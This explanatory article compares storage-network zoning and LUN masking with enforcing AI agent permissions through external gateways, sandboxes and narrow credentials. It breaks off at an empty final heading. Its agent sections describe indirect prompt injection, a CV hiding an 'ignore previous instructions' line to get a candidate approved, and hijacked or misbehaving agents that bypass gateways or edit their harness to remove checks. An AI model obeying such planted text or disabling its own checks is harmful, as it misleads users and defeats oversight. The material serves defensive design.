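# Enforcing AI agent permissions outside the agent, compared with zoning and LUN masking in storage networks

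## Storage networks, AI agents and enforcement outside the requester

A storage area network (SAN) is a dedicated network through which many servers share a pool of disks. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can send an email, change a database or issue a refund. Operators of both systems need to limit what the requesting software can do even when they cannot trust it. Storage engineers put rules in the network's switches and disk arrays, and those rules hold whatever the server's software requests. Builders of AI agents now take a similar approach, using checks in separate services, operating-system boundaries and narrow credentials. How much of the storage guarantee carries over to agents depends on what each requester can ask for and how much of a request's meaning is available to the component that checks it.

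### Servers, switches and arrays

A server's operating system normally manages a disk on the assumption that no other machine writes to it. It lays a file system over the disk's numbered blocks to record which blocks belong to which file. A storage area network (SAN) preserves that arrangement over a network. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list its building blocks as host computers (in practice, servers), switches and storage arrays. Each host has a host bus adapter, a card that connects it to the storage network. Switches carry traffic between the adapters and the arrays, which are cabinets of disks or flash drives with their own controllers. An array divides its capacity into logical units, each of which appears to a server as one disk. A logical unit number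 (LUN) identifies a unit, but Chandramouli and Hibbard note that people often, and inaccurately, call the device itself a LUN.

The server port that sends commands is the initiator, and the storage port that receives them is the target. The most important commands read or write a given number of blocks on a logical unit, starting at a given block. These commands don't indicate whether the blocks hold a payroll file or a holiday photo.

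Two servers that each treat the same logical unit as private will overwrite each other's file-system records and soon corrupt the data, even if neither is malicious. A server under an attacker's control can do worse. SANs therefore restrict access in two ways. Zoning, in the switches, limits which ports may communicate, and LUN masking limits which initiators may use which logical units. An administrator can also mask inside the server, in the host adapter's firmware or driver, but Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend masking as close to the data and as far from the client as possible. That makes the array a better place than the switch, and the switch a better place than the host adapter. One reason to do this is that an intruder who takes over a server's operating system may be able to replace the adapter's driver, but doesn't gain control of the array by doing so.

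### Models, harnesses and tools

*Agent Safety is a Box*, a January 2026 essay by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. The harness sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as a refund with an order number and an amount. The harness reads the call, runs the operation or forwards it to an outside service, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it. An outside service usually also requires a credential, a key or token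 that it accepts as proof of the requester's identity. The harness or an intermediary attaches it.

Brooker points out that a model affects the world only through tool calls, which other software can inspect and refuse.

Having a tool is also different from having permission to use it in a given way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, defines a grant as the authority a user delegates to an agent for a task. A grant carries conditions and stays within the organization's policy. An approval is narrower and consists of a person explicitly confirming a sensitive operation or an extension of the grant. In the survey's running example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. Permission to read a record does not include permission to send it to someone else, even if the assistant has a working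 email tool.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that the requester cannot avoid is older than either technology. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's advice to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Most defenses at the time put a barrier around the machine and its users. The panel worried about a malicious user inside that barrier, who had a legitimate account and could run arbitrary programs. It concluded that the defense against such a user must be part of whatever controls program execution, and must limit each program's references to those that an external authority has allowed.

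Anderson called this concept a reference monitor. One can picture it as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device, another program). Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read or write. When a subject refers to an object, a mechanism consults the table and lets the reference through or stops it. Anderson set three requirements for that mechanism:

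- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check has no need to evade it.
- It must run on every access. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The Honeywell 635 computer, described in Anderson's report, is a good example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not run on every access. Even if GCOS itself is counted as the mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and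 several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson did not think such exercises could ever prove a system secure, because a team that fails to break in may have missed a flaw.

Two related design principles, complete mediation and least privilege, recur throughout the field. Complete mediation extends Anderson's every-access rule to start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it makes remembered decisions suspect because permissions may have changed since the last check. Least privilege means that each program and user holds only the permissions the job needs. It governs what goes in the table, which Anderson's three requirements leave open, so a monitor can meet all three and still protect nothing if its table permits everything.

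A storage administrator can usually apply least privilege from a list, because a database server tends to need the same logical units from week to week. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is harder with agents, because an agent chooses its own route to a goal and different routes need different permissions. For example, the assistant with the report could process the records locally or use a hosted service, which would receive a copy of the inputs. Complete mediation is also harder, because one action can affect several tools and services, or other agents that have taken over part of the work.

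The reference monitor also has limits that no implementation removes. Anderson's version assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. It also checks only whether a reference is permitted, so even when it works as designed, a user with the right to overwrite a file can fill it with rubbish.

### Compromised and misbehaving agents

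Anderson's malicious user was a person, but with agents, hostile instructions can also arrive in the material the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the applicant has steered a system they cannot access directly. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for the system to pick up later.

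The title refers to a well-known attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data is never run. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, or scan for known attacks. David C expects these measures to lower the risk but doubts that any will remove it. The practical advice is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

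An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks on a model, including planted backdoors, from the risk that an uncompromised model threatens security anyway, for instance by meeting its literal goal in a way nobody intended. When it announced the request, NIST described this second risk as harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". An agent is compromised if an attacker steers its requests, and misbehaving if it acts outside its task with no attacker involved. These cases roughly correspond to a storage network's server that an intruder controls and one whose faulty driver writes to the wrong disk.

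A rule enforced outside the agent blocks a forbidden request regardless of its cause. For example, it stops a forbidden 400-dollar refund whether a planted email or the model's own confusion led the agent to request it. The cause matters more for defenses that act earlier. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't stop an agent that misbehaves on its own, because the agent's input contains no such instructions.

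### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

A rule such as "never refund more than the purchase price", written into the agent's instructions, may work nearly all the time, but it fails every part of Anderson's standard. An attacker can counteract the rule by adding text to the same input stream. The rule makes some outputs more likely than others, but nothing forces the model to apply it before each call. No available analysis can show that a large model will obey it for every possible input.

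Brooker reaches the same conclusion by considering why people use agents. Agents can get past obstacles that no programmer foresaw, and a safety measure inside the agent has to restrain that same flexibility. Brooker says prompting and steering improve success rates and cost but are "insufficient for safety". Brooker instead proposes a box, which is a deterministic and exact layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. In the cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks all its network traffic except to a gateway, which checks tool calls against a written policy. Without that block, the agent could bypass the gateway and its policy checks.

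Brooker uses refunds as an example. If the box enforces a rule that a refund cannot exceed the original price and that each order gets at most one, the largest possible loss can be calculated regardless of what the agent has read. The essay's sample policy is looser. It lets one named user call the refund tool when the amount is below 500, but doesn't check the purchase price or earlier refunds. Even if the box enforced this policy perfectly, a hijacked agent could refund 499 on a 20-dollar order and then do it again. To enforce the stronger rule, the box needs facts about the order and its history from a component that the agent cannot influence. Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools themselves must not have side effects that an agent could exploit.

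AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* makes the same case, but AWS sells such a gateway and employs Brooker, so its article and his essay are not independent evidence. David C advises building deterministic safeguards, with no language model in them, that constrain what the system can do. This advice carries more weight here because it comes from a government body that has no gateway to sell. AWS also expects that specialized agents may one day replace some of the deterministic rules in the box. That would be a significant loss, because a supervising model is at least as hard to analyze completely as the model it supervises, and if it reads the same documents, an attacker can write instructions for it too.

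The comparison with storage works best when "the agent" includes its harness and anything else it could rewrite. The harness is separate from the model, so a check there can refuse a call that a planted instruction produced. But if the agent can run commands on the machine that hosts the harness, with enough rights to edit the harness's files, it can remove the check. The check is then inside the requester, like a mask in a server's own adapter driver.

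### A provisional table of counterparts

On that reading the parts of the two systems pair up as follows. The pairings are provisional, and each has a weak point.

| Storage network | AI agent | Where the pairing is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Agent, including its harness | An initiator has its own port identity; an agent may use a person's credentials, so that a service cannot tell the two apart |
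| Switch with zoning | Gateway, or a limit on network access | Zoning concerns which ports may communicate; a gateway can also read the operation and its arguments |
| Array with LUN masking | Service that holds the data | An array stores and returns blocks; a service may also send messages or move money |
| Logical unit | Resource, such as a mailbox or a code repository | A logical unit is a bounded set of blocks; one operation on a resource can have effects in several others |

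One organization commonly runs the servers, switches and arrays of a SAN, and its administrators can inspect the rules at every point. An AI agent, by contrast, often calls services that other companies run. The agent's owner can choose which credential to present but may have little say over what those services check.

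## How zoning and LUN masking limit what a server can reach

When a server in a storage network powers on, it builds a list of the storage it may use by sending a fixed series of requests, first to the switches and then to the array. Either can reject a request or leave something out of the answer. The steps below are for Fibre Channel, the network technology that SANs commonly use.

### Names and addresses

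A Fibre Channel port has a name and an address. The name is a World Wide Name (WWN), a 64-bit number that is meant to be globally unique and stays the same when the equipment restarts. A device has one WWN for itself and another for each of its ports. The address is a 24-bit number that a switch assigns when the port joins the network, so it can change.

Data crosses the network in frames, each with a short header and up to 2,112 bytes of content. *Fibre Channel Zone Server MIB* (DeSanti, Vivek and colleagues, 2007), an internet standard for managing zones, explains that each frame carries the addresses of its source and destination ports. The header has no room for the ports' WWNs, so a switch that enforces a rule about WWNs has to work out which addresses they currently have.

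### From power-on to the first read

*SAN Overview* (Casamento and Mazurek, 2021) traces the exchanges for a server and an array on the same switch. The server's port first logs in to the fabric, which is the connected switches as a whole. The switch replies with an address, 010400 in hexadecimal, whose first two digits are the switch's number. The switch gives an address to any device on an enabled port unless an administrator has added a rule restricting logins. Broadcom's *SAN Design and Best Practices* (2025), a guide to the company's Brocade switches, describes one such rule, a list of the WWNs that may connect through a particular switch port. If a device with any other WWN tries to log in there, the login fails and the switch disables the port, leaving the device without a working link.

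Once the server has an address, it can log in to the directory service, which the switches run at the reserved address FFFFFC. It then registers itself, but neither step gives it any storage yet. According to IBM Redbooks, the most useful items in the server's entry include the port's address, the port's own WWN and the WWN of the device the port belongs to. In Casamento and Mazurek's example, the server also registers as an initiator that uses SCSI, the standard set of storage commands.

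Zoning first limits the server when it queries the directory for other SCSI ports. A zone is a group of ports that may communicate, and the directory returns only ports that share a zone with the server. In the example it returns one address, 011F00, which belongs to the array. An array outside the server's zones is missing from the reply, and the server gets no error, so it can't tell a hidden array from one that doesn't exist. When a device later joins or leaves, the switches notify servers registered for these notices, which can then query the directory again, but Broadcom's switches send the notices only to devices in the affected zones.

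The server now contacts the array directly. According to CBT Nuggets, a training company, a port login opens a session between the two ports, and a process login then sets up the use of SCSI within it. If the switch enforces zones on traffic, it checks the port login and discards it when the two ports share no zone. Brocade's administrator's guide for version 7.1 of its switch software places this check at the port where the destination is attached, so the login may cross the whole fabric before it is discarded. The array never receives the request, so the server gets no acceptance. The administrator may find more information in the switch's log than the server gets. NetApp's *Multiple "NOT ZONED" events reported under errdump logs for Brocade switch* reproduces log lines from September 2022 in which a switch recorded port logins as "NOT ZONED".

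If the logins succeed, the server sends the array a REPORT LUNS command to ask for its logical units. According to FlackBox's tutorial *Fibre Channel SAN Part 3*, the array uses its masking rules to grant access to units at the process login. Hafner (2000), then at IBM, wrote *A Detailed Proposal For Access Controls* for the committee that maintains SCSI. Under the proposal, the array's reply lists only the units that the server may use. If the server sends an inquiry about any other unit, the array answers that no device is present.

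In earlier drafts of the proposal, every server saw every unit and got an error when it tried to use a forbidden one. Hafner switched to hiding forbidden units, partly so that servers wouldn't waste resources on units they could never use. As a result, a mistake in the masking rules can look the same from the server as a disk that nobody has created. Commands with the names Hafner proposed entered the SCSI standard, but GlobalSpec's summary of a later edition lists them as obsolete. Administrators now set masks through the array's own management software.

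Finally, the server sends a read request. The array returns the data in frames that each hold at most 2,112 bytes, so a 64-kilobyte read takes at least 32 frames, and then sends a status message. The mask still applies to reads. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe arrays that ignore or reject requests from any server port missing from their lists. In Hafner's design, if an administrator withdraws a unit after the server has found it, the next read fails with "logical unit not supported" and the array returns no data.

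### How a zone identifies its members

Access rules in a SAN apply to machines. *Storage Security* (Hibbard, 2024), a paper for the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA) and the Fibre Channel Industry Association (FCIA), contrasts these rules with the more familiar ones for users and groups. The array cannot identify which person or program on the server requested a block.

An administrator therefore has to decide what identifies the machine. DeSanti and colleagues list five ways to specify a member of a zone:

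- the WWN of the device's port;
- that port's current address;
- the WWN of the whole device, which may cover several ports;
- the WWN of the switch port at the other end of the cable;
- the switch's number together with the physical port number.

Most practical advice concerns whether to identify a device by its port's WWN or by the physical port number. Broadcom recommends the WWN, because an administrator can then move a device anywhere in the fabric without changing its zone. *Securing Fibre Channel Storage Area Networks*, a fact sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), prefers the port number, because an attacker can fake a WWN in software but can't change which socket a cable is plugged into. However, if a zone uses port numbers, any device plugged into the right socket inherits the access.

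Chandramouli and Hibbard lean towards WWNs where an unauthorized person might reach the switches, and towards port numbers where access to the building is well protected. The choice therefore depends on whether an intruder is more likely to take over a server or to plug in a cable in the machine room. Neither option determines what the switch does with a frame that breaks the zoning rule.

### How the network enforces a zone

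In soft zoning, a switch enforces a zone only by filtering the directory's answers. Cisco's *Configuring and Managing Zones* explains that the restrictions then apply only during the exchange with the name server (the directory service). According to DeSanti and colleagues, this relies on servers not sending traffic to addresses they didn't get from the directory. A correctly working server will comply, but if a server's software already has the array's address or guesses it, the switch won't stop frames sent there.

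Guessing an address isn't very hard. An address has 24 bits, and the first 8 identify the switch. A server on the same switch as the array has the same first 8 bits in its own address, which leaves 65,536 possibilities. In Casamento and Mazurek's example, both addresses end in 00. If every address on the switch followed that pattern, 256 attempts would cover them all.

With hard zoning, the switch also drops frames between ports that share no zone. NetApp's *What is the difference between hard zoning and soft zoning* describes a check on each frame before delivery, which is much closer to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every access. Soft zoning relies on the requester not to contact ports it wasn't shown. A shortened list of tools would rely on an AI agent in the same way if nothing checked the agent's calls.

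Brocade's guide for version 8.0.1 distinguishes frame-based enforcement, in which the switch's hardware checks every frame, from session-based enforcement, in which it checks only the frames that set up a session, such as the port login. With session-based enforcement, the 32 data frames of a 64-kilobyte read pass unchecked. The switch blocks a login that zoning forbids, but the array has to refuse commands from a port that never logged in.

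An administrator can end up with the weaker, session-based enforcement by accident. Brocade's switches use frame-based enforcement if a zone identifies all its members in the same way, either by WWN or by switch and port number. If the zone mixes the two, the switches fall back to session-based enforcement. So adding one member in the other notation reduces the checking for that zone, although the list of permitted ports looks just as strict.

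Since identification and enforcement are separate choices, they can combine in four ways:

| | Zone lists physical switch ports | Zone lists WWNs |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch filters directory answers only** | A device in a listed socket learns the array's address; a device elsewhere can still use an address it already has | A device with a listed WWN learns the address from any socket; other devices can still use an address they already have |
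| **Switch also drops frames** | Only devices in listed sockets can exchange frames with the array | Only devices that present a listed WWN can exchange frames with the array, from any socket |

The NSA fact sheet recommends hard zoning based on port numbers and, where that isn't feasible, hard zoning based on the WWNs of ports. The fallback changes how zone members are identified, but the switch still drops frames between devices that don't share a zone.

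### Two meanings of "hard" and "soft"

Hibbard's 2024 paper for SNIA and FCIA distinguishes soft from hard zoning by how each is enforced. Soft zoning filters directory answers, while hard zoning restricts forwarding in the switch's chip. The paper explicitly allows hard zoning "based on WWN". The July 2026 draft of NIST SP 800-209r1, which Hibbard wrote with Chandramouli, merges the choice of enforcement with the choice of how to identify zone members. It first describes soft zoning as hiding ports that outsiders can still reach by guessing an address, but then ties soft zoning to WWNs and defines hard zoning by its use of physical port numbers.

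If a zone lists WWNs and the switch drops every frame from outside it, the zone is hard under the 2024 definition but soft under the 2026 draft's definition, even though a server outside the zone could not reach a device inside it by guessing the device's address.

The two meanings of "soft zoning" could lead an administrator to a bad configuration. The NIST draft says soft zoning may be preferable if unauthorized people could reach the physical ports. That is a sound reason to identify zone members by WWN, but someone who reads "soft" in the 2024 sense might instead set up a zone that filters directory answers and lets the frames through. That zone would not protect against someone with physical access to the ports, and it would remove the frame filtering that protects against every server in the fabric. The draft also states a general preference for hard zoning elsewhere, which makes its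 advice even harder to follow.

A smaller problem is that the 2024 paper describes hard zoning as immune to a server that presents a false identity. Dropping frames doesn't prevent this if the zoning rule still identifies servers by WWN. The claim holds if something also limits which WWNs may connect through a given switch port, such as port binding, which the same paper describes.

Other documents confuse the terms too. ATO Pathways' *Hard zoning is not used to protect the SAN*, a reposted security checklist item, calls a zone hard if hardware enforces it, but then uses "soft" and "WWN-enforced" as synonyms. NetApp says the terms describe how a zone is enforced, not how it is defined, but it applies "soft" to Brocade's mixed zones, for which Brocade's own guide claims session-based hardware enforcement. To know what a switch does, an administrator has to find out whether it drops frames,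 and which ones. NetApp advises checking the manual for the particular model.

### Building and activating zones

Zoning limits a server only if the rules in force are the ones the administrator intended. DeSanti and colleagues distinguish the zones an administrator has defined from the active zone set, which the fabric currently enforces. Only one set can be active at a time, and edits to the stored definitions have no effect until someone activates them. In the more careful of two management modes, one switch locks the others against competing changes, sends them the new rules, and puts the rules into effect once all of them accept. Chandramouli and Hibbard still warn that some security changes may not reach every switch reliably. They recommend a review at least yearly, and at least quarterly in sensitive environments.

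A default setting determines whether devices can connect when no rule applies. Broadcom advises setting it to "No Access", so that disabling the zones leaves devices isolated instead of connecting them all.

The size of a zone matters too, because every member of an ordinary zone may communicate with every other. Broadcom recommends zones with one initiator and one target, partly so that a change to one server doesn't disturb the rest. At that size, a hundred servers that each use the same four array ports need 400 zones. Broadcom's alternative is a peer zone, in which designated ports, usually the array's, may communicate with all the others, but the others may not communicate with each other. One peer zone could replace the 400, though it would generate more change notices.

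In target-driven zoning, the array gives the switch the zone's definition. This saves work, but it makes the switch's rules less independent of the array's. If one wrong entry in the array's software determined both the zoning and the masking, zoning would not catch the mistake.

### Host A and Host B

Even when perfectly enforced, zoning controls only which ports a server can reach. In an example from Hibbard, an array lets Host A use logical units A and B, and Host B use units B and C. Suppose that all three units are available through one array port. Both hosts need to reach that port, so the administrator puts each host in a separate zone with it. The hosts can't exchange frames with each other, but the switch's rules don't cover logical units, so each host can reach all three unless the array masks them.

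| Logical unit | Host A, zoning alone | Host B, zoning alone | Host A, zoning and masking | Host B, zoning and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Masking removes two of the six possible pairings (Host A with unit C, and Host B with unit A). An administrator could get the same result from zoning by giving each unit its own array port, but that is impractical on an array with hundreds of units.

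FlackBox's *Fibre Channel SAN Part 2* explains the need for masking with an example of two servers that have no disks of their own. Each starts up from its own logical unit on the array. Without a mask, either server could connect to the other's unit and corrupt the files that the other server needs to start. The tutorial's mask for each unit lists only the WWN of the server the unit belongs to.

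Unit B is different because both hosts may use it. The mask gives them access but doesn't control how they share the unit. Hafner leaves that to coordination within the group, for instance through SCSI reservations, which let one server claim a unit temporarily. If Host A and Host B each treat unit B as a private disk, their writes will damage its contents, and the array will allow those writes.

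The same unit can also have a different number for each host. In Hafner's scheme, the array keeps a separate numbering for each initiator, so unit B might be number 1 for Host A and number 0 for Host B. This helps because some servers need a particular unit at number 0, possibly to start from. But reassigning a number can corrupt data, a risk that a simple yes-or-no table doesn't show. If Host A has writes waiting for its number 1 and an administrator reassigns that number to unit C, the writes go to unit C and corrupt it. Adding a number is safe because no commands are waiting for it, and deleting one is safe because any waiting commands fail. Hafner advises reassigning a number only when the affected servers are shut down or idle.

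### Where the mask should sit

A mask in the host adapter is part of the server it restricts, so an intruder or a careless software update there may change it. The same is true of the controls that Chandramouli and Hibbard describe above the adapter, such as operating-system settings for which devices to mount. An adapter mask also has a poor default, because a new server has no mask until someone configures one. Hafner wanted enforcement at the array partly to reverse this default. A new server then gets no access to restricted storage until an administrator adds it, and it needs no special software to be kept out.

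A switch can mask units from outside the server, but this takes more processing than zoning. Zoning uses the addresses in a frame's header, while masking requires the switch to interpret the SCSI commands inside the frame. *Methods and structure for LUN masking in a switching device* (USPTO, 2016), a patent, describes a switch that collects information about the logical units on each array, intercepts REPORT LUNS commands from servers, and answers with only the units that the server may use. A switch that only filtered this list would have the same weakness as soft zoning, because a server could still try an unlisted unit by number, so the switch must also check other commands. It also depends on a second-hand record of the array's units, which must be kept current.

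A mask on the array is next to the data. The array receives every command for its units, whichever switch carried it, and already knows which units exist. Chandramouli and Hibbard's rule is to mask close to the data and far from the client, which puts the array first, then a core switch, then an edge switch (one at the outside of the fabric, where servers typically connect), and the host adapter last. The NSA fact sheet also puts the array first and the switch second. It mentions that masks can exist on servers but doesn't recommend them even as a fallback.

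Even when the array is the preferred place for masking, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining it with controls on the host and the switch, and an adapter mask can still stop a healthy server from mounting the wrong disk by mistake. They also point out that copies of a unit need their own access rules, whether the copy is a replica or a snapshot, which preserves the unit's contents at one moment. A server with access to the original often should have no access to the copy. If Host A is allowed to write to unit B and all its snapshots, one fault on Host A could destroy both the data and the means of recovering it.

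These masks protect only whole logical units. Hafner's early drafts included access rules for parts of a unit, but Hafner removed them in or before 2000 because there was "no driving force" behind such detail. Host A may therefore read and overwrite every block of unit B, including blocks that hold files its own operating system would not let the requesting user open.

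## What storage controls still protect when a server is compromised

Suppose an attacker gains full control of Host A, the server from the earlier example that may use logical units A and B but not C. The attacker can replace any software on the server, send any storage command from it, and use every password and key it holds. A mask in the host adapter no longer provides any protection, but the switches and the array still enforce their rules.

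### Units outside the mask and units inside it

Unit C stays out of the attacker's reach only if the array correctly identifies which server sent each command, the array's own software is sound, and the attacker cannot edit the rules. If the array's software fails, nothing else on the array can be relied on. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that altered storage software could give servers incorrect data while the stored data is intact, or falsely report that snapshots exist.

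The array does, however, carry out the attacker's commands to units A and B, because they come from a permitted initiator and name permitted units. Ransomware, which encrypts stored data so that the attacker can demand payment for its return, needs only this access. It reads blocks and writes encrypted versions back, which the array receives as ordinary reads and writes. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that some attackers copy the data out first, so that they can threaten to publish it if the victim doesn't pay.

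Host B also uses unit B, so it loses that data too. If Host B runs programs stored there, the attacker could alter one of them from Host A, take over Host B when it next runs that program, and then read unit C with Host B's own access. The array would have enforced its mask correctly throughout. An administrator who wants to know what a compromised server could reach therefore has to treat every shared unit as a possible route to another server.

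Narrower permissions can reduce the harm. *Security Features of the Cisco MDS 9000 Family of Multilayer Storage Switches* (Dale, 2003) describes switches that could block all writes to a chosen unit. If Host A only needed to read unit B, such a rule would stop both the encryption and the altered program, but not the theft of data.

### Why a World Wide Name is weak identity

An array's mask typically lists servers by WWN, which each server supplies at login and its software can fake. Hibbard explains that WWNs aren't secret either, since the switches' directory returns them in reply to ordinary queries. If Host A presents Host B's WWN and nothing else checks it, the array applies Host B's mask and gives Host A access to unit C.

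The NSA's *Best Practices for Storage Networks* (2007) says administrators should never rely on the WWN of a whole device alone, because it is "easily spoofed". For masking, it recommends the port's WWN, or ideally both. Requiring both means an attacker has to find out more, but a server under the attacker's control supplies both names, so neither proves the server's identity.

Hard zoning by physical switch port stops a server from changing its zone with a false WWN, but it may not stop the server from using one to get past the LUN mask. Host A and Host B use the same array port, so Host A has a legitimate path to that port, and the mask still identifies hosts by WWN.

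Port binding addresses this gap by limiting which WWNs may log in at each switch port. Cisco calls it port security, and its switches also report rejected logins. On Cisco switches, a device bound to one port can log in only at that port. An attacker who controls Host A remotely can change its WWN but can't move its cable, so a login under Host B's WWN fails. An unbound port could still accept a false WWN, and the NSA recommends binding every connected port.

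### Authentication and the stolen secret

Port binding ties a name to a socket, but it doesn't make the server prove its identity. The Fibre Channel Security Protocols (FC-SP) standards add ways to do that. Hibbard lists five authentication protocols in the 2012 edition, including one that uses digital certificates. The most prominent in vendors' documents is the Diffie-Hellman Challenge Handshake Authentication Protocol (DH-CHAP), which relies on a shared secret. In outline, a switch uses it to check a server as follows:

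1. The switch sends the server a random number, called a challenge.
2. The server combines the challenge with its secret and returns a hash, a short value from which it is impractical to recover the secret.
3. The switch, or a central authentication server acting for it, makes the same calculation and accepts the server if the results match.

The secret never crosses the network. The NSA guide requires a new challenge each time, since an eavesdropper could otherwise record a correct answer and resend it. The optional Diffie-Hellman exchange lets the two sides derive a shared key, which they can use to protect later traffic. Cisco notes that DH-CHAP does not prevent interception by itself, and encrypting the frames requires a separate mechanism.

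The standard also covers direct authentication between a server and an array. Chandramouli and Hibbard want every server and switch to authenticate before joining the network, but the equipment has to support it. Cisco, for example, requires a host adapter with suitable firmware and drivers for a server to authenticate to a switch.

An attacker with full control of Host A can use the host's secret, even if the adapter never reveals it, by having the adapter answer challenges. DH-CHAP then correctly confirms that the commands come from Host A, and the attacker keeps access to units A and B. FC-SP products must let the other side repeat the check at any time, but the attacker can answer again.

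Authentication still stops Host A from posing as Host B, provided the two have different secrets. Similarly, Cisco notes that if each switch has its own password, one compromised switch doesn't expose the others' passwords, but administrators have many passwords to maintain. Cisco recommends a central authentication server for fabrics of more than five switches.

The attacker might also copy Host A's secret to another machine. That machine could pass DH-CHAP as Host A, but port binding would reject it at any socket other than Host A's. The two controls therefore cover different cases:

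| Check on the server's identity | Host A uses its own WWN | Host A presents Host B's WWN | Another machine, on a different socket, uses Host A's WWN and secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWN only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Port binding | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| DH-CHAP with separate secrets | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Port binding and DH-CHAP | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

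Better identity checks make no difference in the first case, because Host A really is Host A.

### Virtual machines behind one adapter

Many physical servers run a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. These virtual machines commonly share a host adapter, and Cisco points out that nothing then separates their storage traffic. If a payroll system and a test system share an adapter, the array treats them as one initiator. The array's mask has to permit every unit that either system needs, so only the hypervisor stops the test system from reading the payroll data. A service faces a similar problem when an agent uses a person's credentials.

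N_Port ID virtualization (NPIV) lets several virtual ports share one physical port. Each virtual port has its own address and WWN, so an administrator can zone and mask it separately. The array can then refuse a request for the payroll logical unit that arrives under the test system's identity, even if the hypervisor's disk settings are wrong.

Administrators still have to trust the hypervisor, because it controls which identity each virtual machine's commands go out under. An attacker who breaks out of the test system and into the hypervisor can use the payroll system's virtual port too. Port binding won't prevent this, since both WWNs belong on the same socket. Binding also gets looser if administrators want to move virtual machines between physical servers, because the switches must then accept each machine's WWN at several sockets.

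### The systems that edit the rules

An attacker with a storage administrator's login can add Host A to unit C's mask without faking a WWN. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore want storage to be controlled separately from servers. Their test is whether someone who takes over a server, or its administrator's role, could then "trivially compromise" its data, backups and replicas.

At a minimum, they want whoever creates logical units and assigns them to servers not to administer servers or control backups. Servers should also be unable to change their own backup settings. Otherwise an attacker on Host A could turn off its backups, wait, and then encrypt the data.

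Separate administrator roles achieve little if everyone logs in from the same compromised machine. The 2007 NSA guide recommends that administrators manage each device through a cable plugged into its console port or, if they have to work remotely, over a management network with no connection to any other. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that administrators' workstations, including those at home, need protection at least as strict as that of the data they manage. Malware on a management machine could steal credentials, corrupt data and compromise future backups.

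Some arrays can defeat this separation because they accept administrative commands through reads and writes to a special block device, which vendors call a "command device" or "gatekeeper". An array normally stores what it receives without interpreting it, but it treats data written to this device as commands. If Host A's mask includes such a device, an attacker who can send only permitted reads and writes may still be able to reconfigure the array. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise eliminating these devices where possible. Otherwise, only approved management servers should have access to them, and administrators should scan the network for any they have overlooked.

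Servers that work together on shared data in a cluster sometimes legitimately need administrative rights over the array. In that case the draft limits each server to the units it has to control and the actions it has to perform. A compromised server in the cluster could still misuse those rights, but it could not use them to reassign a unit that belongs to someone else.

### Recovering from writes the array allowed

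The array will carry out harmful writes to units A and B, so the remaining protection has to come from copies that Host A can't change. The quickest to restore is usually a snapshot, which saves space by storing only the differences from a unit's main copy. If the attacker encrypts unit B, the array can still reconstruct it as it was at the last snapshot before the encryption. An organization that can tolerate losing no more than five minutes of data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes. It also needs enough space for the old version of nearly every block, because encrypting an entire unit changes almost all of them.

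An attacker can defeat snapshots by waiting until the clean ones expire. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of keeping hourly snapshots for 48 hours. If an attacker corrupts a file and nobody notices for three days, every remaining snapshot contains the corrupted version. They also describe attackers who interfere with the backup process and return once the only good copies are too old to be useful. A synchronous replica, which copies each write to a second site in real time, doesn't solve this because it copies the attacker's writes too.

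Storage systems can also make copies immutable, so that nobody can alter or delete them until a set period has passed. This matters most when the attacker has stolen an administrator's login, provided the lock also applies to administrators. Immutability doesn't repair data that was already damaged when it was copied, such as files the attacker had encrypted, so Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend longer retention, malware scans and regular test restores.

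For recovery from a deliberate attack, they recommend copies that no server or application can access. This is in effect a LUN mask with no servers on its list, so an attacker with a false WWN has no permitted server to impersonate. The copies must also be self-contained. A snapshot can't be the only recovery copy, because it often becomes unusable if the data it was based on is lost.

These copies belong on separate storage with separate management systems that ordinary administrators' credentials can't access. For sensitive data, the draft limits access to one person or a very small group. Staff restore the data to an isolated environment and check any recovered software for infection before using it in production. This arrangement can't undo the theft of data the attacker has already read.

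### NetApp's claim about compromised agents

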